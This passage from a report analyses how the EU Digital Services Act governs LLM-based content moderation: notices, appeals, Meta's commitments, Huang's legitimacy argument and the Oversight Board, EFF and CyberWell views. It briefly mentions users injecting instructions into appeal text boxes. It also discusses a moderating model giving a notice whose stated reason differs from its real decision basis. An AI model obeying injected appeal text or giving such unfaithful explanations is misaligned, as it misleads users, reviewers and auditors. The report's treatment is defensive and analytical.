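Meta chooses which of its test results to publish, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, gives users the right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their content, whether a person or a model made the decision.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the text from the Council of the EU requires a platform to send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes a post, makes it less visible, stops payments for it or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law applied, why the post breaks it, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of software to find the post or decide the case. Platforms don't have to send a statement to commercial spammers or to users whose contact details they lack.

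Article 17 doesn't require the disclosure about software to include the model's name or its confidence in the decision, so a standard sentence may be enough.

Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported illegal content can also complain if the platform rejected their report. When a model filters the queue, these complaints can expose violations that it wrongly passed.

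Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave those decisions to software alone. A model may therefore make the first moderation decision alone, but not the decision on a complaint about it. The article doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each complaint. An employee who approved 1,000 of a model's recommendations an hour would have less than four seconds for each and would catch few mistakes, but a platform might still call that supervision.

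A user who loses can go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body. The body charges users little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but the body can't force the platform to restore the post.

Article 15 requires platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. The reports must include the number of complaints, the median time taken to decide them and the number of decisions reversed. For automated tools, platforms must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The article doesn't specify which indicators, although the Commission can prescribe a template. Publishing only the overall error rate can mislead users about their chances of a wrongful removal. In the first example in this report's opening section, the system had an error rate of about 5%, yet 85% of the posts it flagged were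 harmless.

Small companies are exempt from the rules on annual reports and complaints, but they still have to give reasons for removals. The largest platforms have additional duties, including independent audits.

### Review and enforcement

No amendment to Articles 15, 17 or 20 of the Digital Services Act appears to have passed by early December 2026. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) expected that a wider EU review of digital legislation could lead to reform of the Act. On December 4, 2026, the Commission invited evidence on how well parts of the Act work, including the complaint and dispute procedures. It aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*).

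Recent enforcement against Meta concerns access to appeals more than the accuracy of moderation decisions. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. Meta offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on November 30, 2026. Meta has four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

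Meta will add a text box to its appeal form and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will also need only two clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content, instead of 11 to 20.

A text box could make a real difference to an appeal. A newspaper in the same position as the one in Hyderabad could use it to explain that its post about the Taliban was news reporting. But if a model helps to decide the appeal, dishonest users can also use the box to give the model instructions, so the platform needs the same defences there as it needs against evasive posts.

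The commitments don't limit how many posts or accounts Meta may wrongly remove. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) calls the improvements superficial and points out that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, didn't deal with automated verdicts. Sekwenz and colleagues cite it as an example of action against deceptive design, because X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts it had verified.

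### What a useful notice contains

Suppose a large platform had the neighbourhood forum's rules and removed the post about the landlord. The table compares a stock message with a notice an LLM could write.

| Required information | Stock message | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | "Your last sentence, 'If he turns up here, he's leaving in an ambulance', threatens your landlord with injury." |
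| Rule | "Your post goes against our rules on violence." | "Rule 3 forbids threatening to injure someone if they do something. Rule 4 allows you to quote his note." |
| Use of software | None | "Software found your post and decided to remove it. No person has reviewed it." |
| Ways to object | "Learn more about our rules." | "You can appeal free of charge for six months. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court." |

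A member who received the stock message might assume that the problem was the landlord's threat to break his legs, the most violent part of the post. He would then defend the quotation in his appeal and lose without learning why. The specific notice lets him argue that he was talking about self-defence, or delete the last sentence and repost the rest.

The same details can help someone evade the rules by showing them which sentence to reword. The Act partly addresses this by exempting commercial spam, but a persistent harasser is still entitled to a specific explanation.

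Platforms used stock messages partly because writing an individual explanation for every removal would have taken reviewers too long. At the October 2026 prices of Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, generating a million notices of 100 tokens each, from prompts of 2,000 tokens, would cost about $250. Article 17 requires reasons to be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and a regulator could argue that it now requires much more precise reasons because LLMs have made them possible.

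### Reasons invented after the verdict

Article 17 requires a notice to state the facts that the platform "relied on". If a model makes a decision for one reason and writes a notice giving another, the notice doesn't meet that requirement, even if the stated reason is plausible.

Suppose a model removes any post that mentions the Taliban without criticising them, but the notice it sends a newspaper gives the reason as the word "welcomed", which it describes as praise. The newspaper reposts the story without the word, and the model removes it again. If the newspaper appeals, the employee who handles the complaint will consider whether "welcomed" is praise, and may never discover that the model is removing ordinary news reports. Auditors who rely on the notices would also investigate the wrong problem.

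Human reviewers and judges also sometimes decide first and find their reasons later. The cause of a decision may not matter if the stated reason is good and the post did break the rule. But someone has to check that independently, because an LLM can argue for either verdict. When researchers asked GPT-3 to explain why the same tweets were and weren't hateful, it did both. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) warns that confident but incorrect output can lead to arbitrary censorship if platforms lack safeguards.

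As a safeguard, a platform could test a notice's faithfulness before sending it by deleting the cited passage from the post and running the model again. If the model would still remove the post, a person should review the case. The test would add one model call per removal, which is manageable because platforms remove far fewer posts than they check.

### Whether accuracy is the wrong measure

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to whether a model's verdicts are correct. Platforms restrict people's speech without a constitution or an election to authorise them, so Huang thinks their main goal should be legitimacy, of which accuracy is only one part. Legitimacy here means using this power in a way that users can justifiably accept.

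Huang divides cases into easy and hard ones. Easy cases have a clear answer, which the platform should give accurately, quickly and openly. In hard cases, the facts are complicated or important values conflict, and people may never agree on the correct verdict, so the platform should give good reasons and let users take part in the process. A model's accuracy on hard cases means little because it depends on whose opinion the researchers treat as correct.

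Huang cites the US Supreme Court as evidence that disagreement is normal. Over about 20 years, the Court decided 43 free speech cases, of which 26 had dissenting opinions and seven were decided five to four. However, the Court mostly chooses difficult cases, so its record is of little use for judging routine moderation. The Reddit logs in *The Gray Area* are a better guide. Moderators disputed about one case in seven, which suggests that hard cases are common, but still a minority.

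Huang also considers perfect accuracy undesirable, because a global platform could achieve it only by choosing one correct answer to every question, even where cultures reasonably differ. This is a good argument against a single worldwide rule on blasphemy, for example, but a much weaker one against a single rule on spam or credible threats, where most people want the same result.

Huang considers LLMs most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for reviewers and helping users take part. Huang expected them to add little in easy cases, partly because they were slower and more expensive than older classifiers. Prices have since fallen so much that cost is a weaker objection, although speed still matters in live chat.

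The biggest difficulty is deciding which cases are hard. If an LLM does this, accuracy is still essential, because the platform needs to know how often the model is right. If 1,000 of 7,000 removals are hard and the model recognises 80% of those, the other 200 will get a quick verdict and little explanation. Models are often overconfident, and human reviewers can also agree on a case that is hard. Both reviewers of the Hyderabad newspaper's post thought it broke the rules, so the platform would probably have classed it as easy.

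An appeal with new information could move an easy case into the hard group. But users can supply that information only if they know why the platform removed their post, which is a reason to send specific notices in easy cases too.

Good reasons also can't make up for a clearly wrong removal. The Hyderabad newspaper's page could not publish for three days, and its post was offline for 36 days. A better explanation would have helped only if it had led to a faster correction. Similarly, giving good reasons for leaving a threat online doesn't protect the person threatened. Reasons matter more in hard cases, where a user may accept losing if the platform has considered their argument. Huang's argument doesn't establish how many users would accept this, which is an empirical question.

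Persuasive notices might discourage people with good grounds from appealing. A platform could test this by having experts check a sample of removals, then sending stock messages to half of the affected users and specific notices to the rest. Useful notices would increase appeals against wrongful removals and reduce appeals against correct ones. If the specific notices reduced appeals equally for wrongful and correct removals, they would be persuading users without helping them judge whether the platform was right. After the test, the platform should correct the mistakes the experts found, whether or not anyone appealed.

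Huang is right that accuracy alone doesn't make moderation acceptable, but goes too far in claiming that efforts to improve accuracy bring little benefit. Most moderation decisions involve cases with a fairly clear answer, and even a small error rate in those cases affects many people.

### Helping people report illegal posts

LLMs can also help people who report posts. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to make it easy for these people to submit a "sufficiently substantiated explanation" of why a post is illegal. If the explanation makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the platform counts as knowing about the post and may become liable for leaving it up. A mistaken but convincing report could therefore lead a cautious platform to remove a legal post.

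Sekwenz and colleagues studied this task in the German experiment described earlier, which compared a single AI suggestion, arguments for and against several legal provisions, and no AI help. Each of the 450 participants saw a feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, which involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, hate speech or drug sales.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the three groups and varied whether the right or wrong advice came first. The wrong advice was either a similar provision (such as incitement instead of hate speech), a related but overly broad one, or one with no bearing on the post.

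People who saw arguments on both sides coped better with wrong advice, while those who saw a single suggestion were faster when it was right. But the single suggestion didn't improve the explanations people wrote, and sometimes made them worse than explanations written without AI. This is a serious drawback, because the platform has to assess those explanations.

Each participant reported only two illegal posts, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to distrust a tool that kept making mistakes. It also didn't test people who report posts maliciously. An LLM could help them make a false report look well founded, although Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit obviously baseless ones.

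A simpler reporting form might help more than better AI. Under its new commitments, Meta will let people choose a common category, such as fraud or illegal goods, instead of asking them for a legal explanation. Someone at Meta, or a model, would then have to work out which law applies. That seems fairer, since Meta can employ lawyers and measure its mistakes.

### What the Oversight Board is asking

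*The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) contrasts the DSA, a public law, with the Oversight Board, a private body that Meta created, and notes that the Board reviews selected, high-impact cases. The Board can order Meta to restore a particular post, which the DSA's dispute settlement bodies can't do, but it hears too few cases to correct mistakes on a large scale.

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into LLM moderation that will produce guidance for the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for comments on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when to pass cases to people, and how to prevent bias and invented output. It also seeks research on images, video and languages with little training data, and proposals for notices, appeals and audits.

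The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. This should make its guidance better informed than comments from other outsiders, but readers may be unable to check some of its conclusions.

In its response to the March announcement, the Oversight Board welcomed several possible benefits of Meta's plan, including better explanations, fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for reviewers. But it objected to LLMs deciding what people may post "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". It wants companies to explain how they align their models with human rights standards, and it called for independent oversight and enough published data to assess Meta's performance.

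### Where EFF and CyberWell differ

EFF takes a more restrictive position on automation. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, the second of two posts in July 2026, York and McSherry (2026) recommend that software help human moderators, not replace them. They want companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias and let users add context to appeals, which human moderators should decide. They also ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, directly or in effect.

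Their main concern is wrongful removal. According to leaked documents they cite, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that 77% of harmless Arabic posts were deleted. The figure also predates LLM moderation, so it doesn't show how LLMs perform, though it is a reason to test them in Arabic.

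EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation. These allow companies to remove posts without human review when they have enough confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. That is hard to reconcile with the recommendation that software never replace moderators, unless companies automate some decisions but keep enough people to handle sensitive cases and appeals.

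CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, worries more about violations that platforms miss. In its submission to the Board's inquiry, CyberWell (2026) describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". It asks companies to consider such coded language, and the jokes and disclaimers people use to disguise hate, when they design and evaluate LLM systems. It also wants platforms to check usernames, comments and audio, and to apply the same rules to accounts with large followings. Like EFF, it sees a need for human oversight.

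These aims conflict when a model can't tell a coded insult from an innocent post. A rule against the juice box emoji would catch some antisemitic posts along with many about children's lunches. A lower threshold for removing posts would address more of CyberWell's concerns but fewer of EFF's. In the Instagram example, though, a model that could interpret the whole video would have plenty of other evidence, so better use of context could serve both groups. They would still disagree about how to treat the remaining uncertain cases.

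CyberWell's request about large accounts is easier to meet, at least in part. A platform can leave the follower count out of the prompt so that the model can't use it to decide whether a post breaks the rules. The platform can still review widely seen posts first, because they can do more harm. But it would also have to check penalties, since a large account could receive the same verdict as others but a lighter punishment.

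EFF wants a person to decide appeals, which is more than the DSA requires. An employee who approves a model's recommendations might satisfy Article 20. The cost of human review seems manageable. If users appealed 5% of a million removals, reviewing all 50,000 appeals at Google's 2024 estimate of 8 cents each would cost $4,000. Even if a careful review took ten times as long, the total would be $40,000, or 4 cents per removed post. Finding qualified reviewers for every language would be harder, and a platform that has cut its language teams may have to rebuild them.
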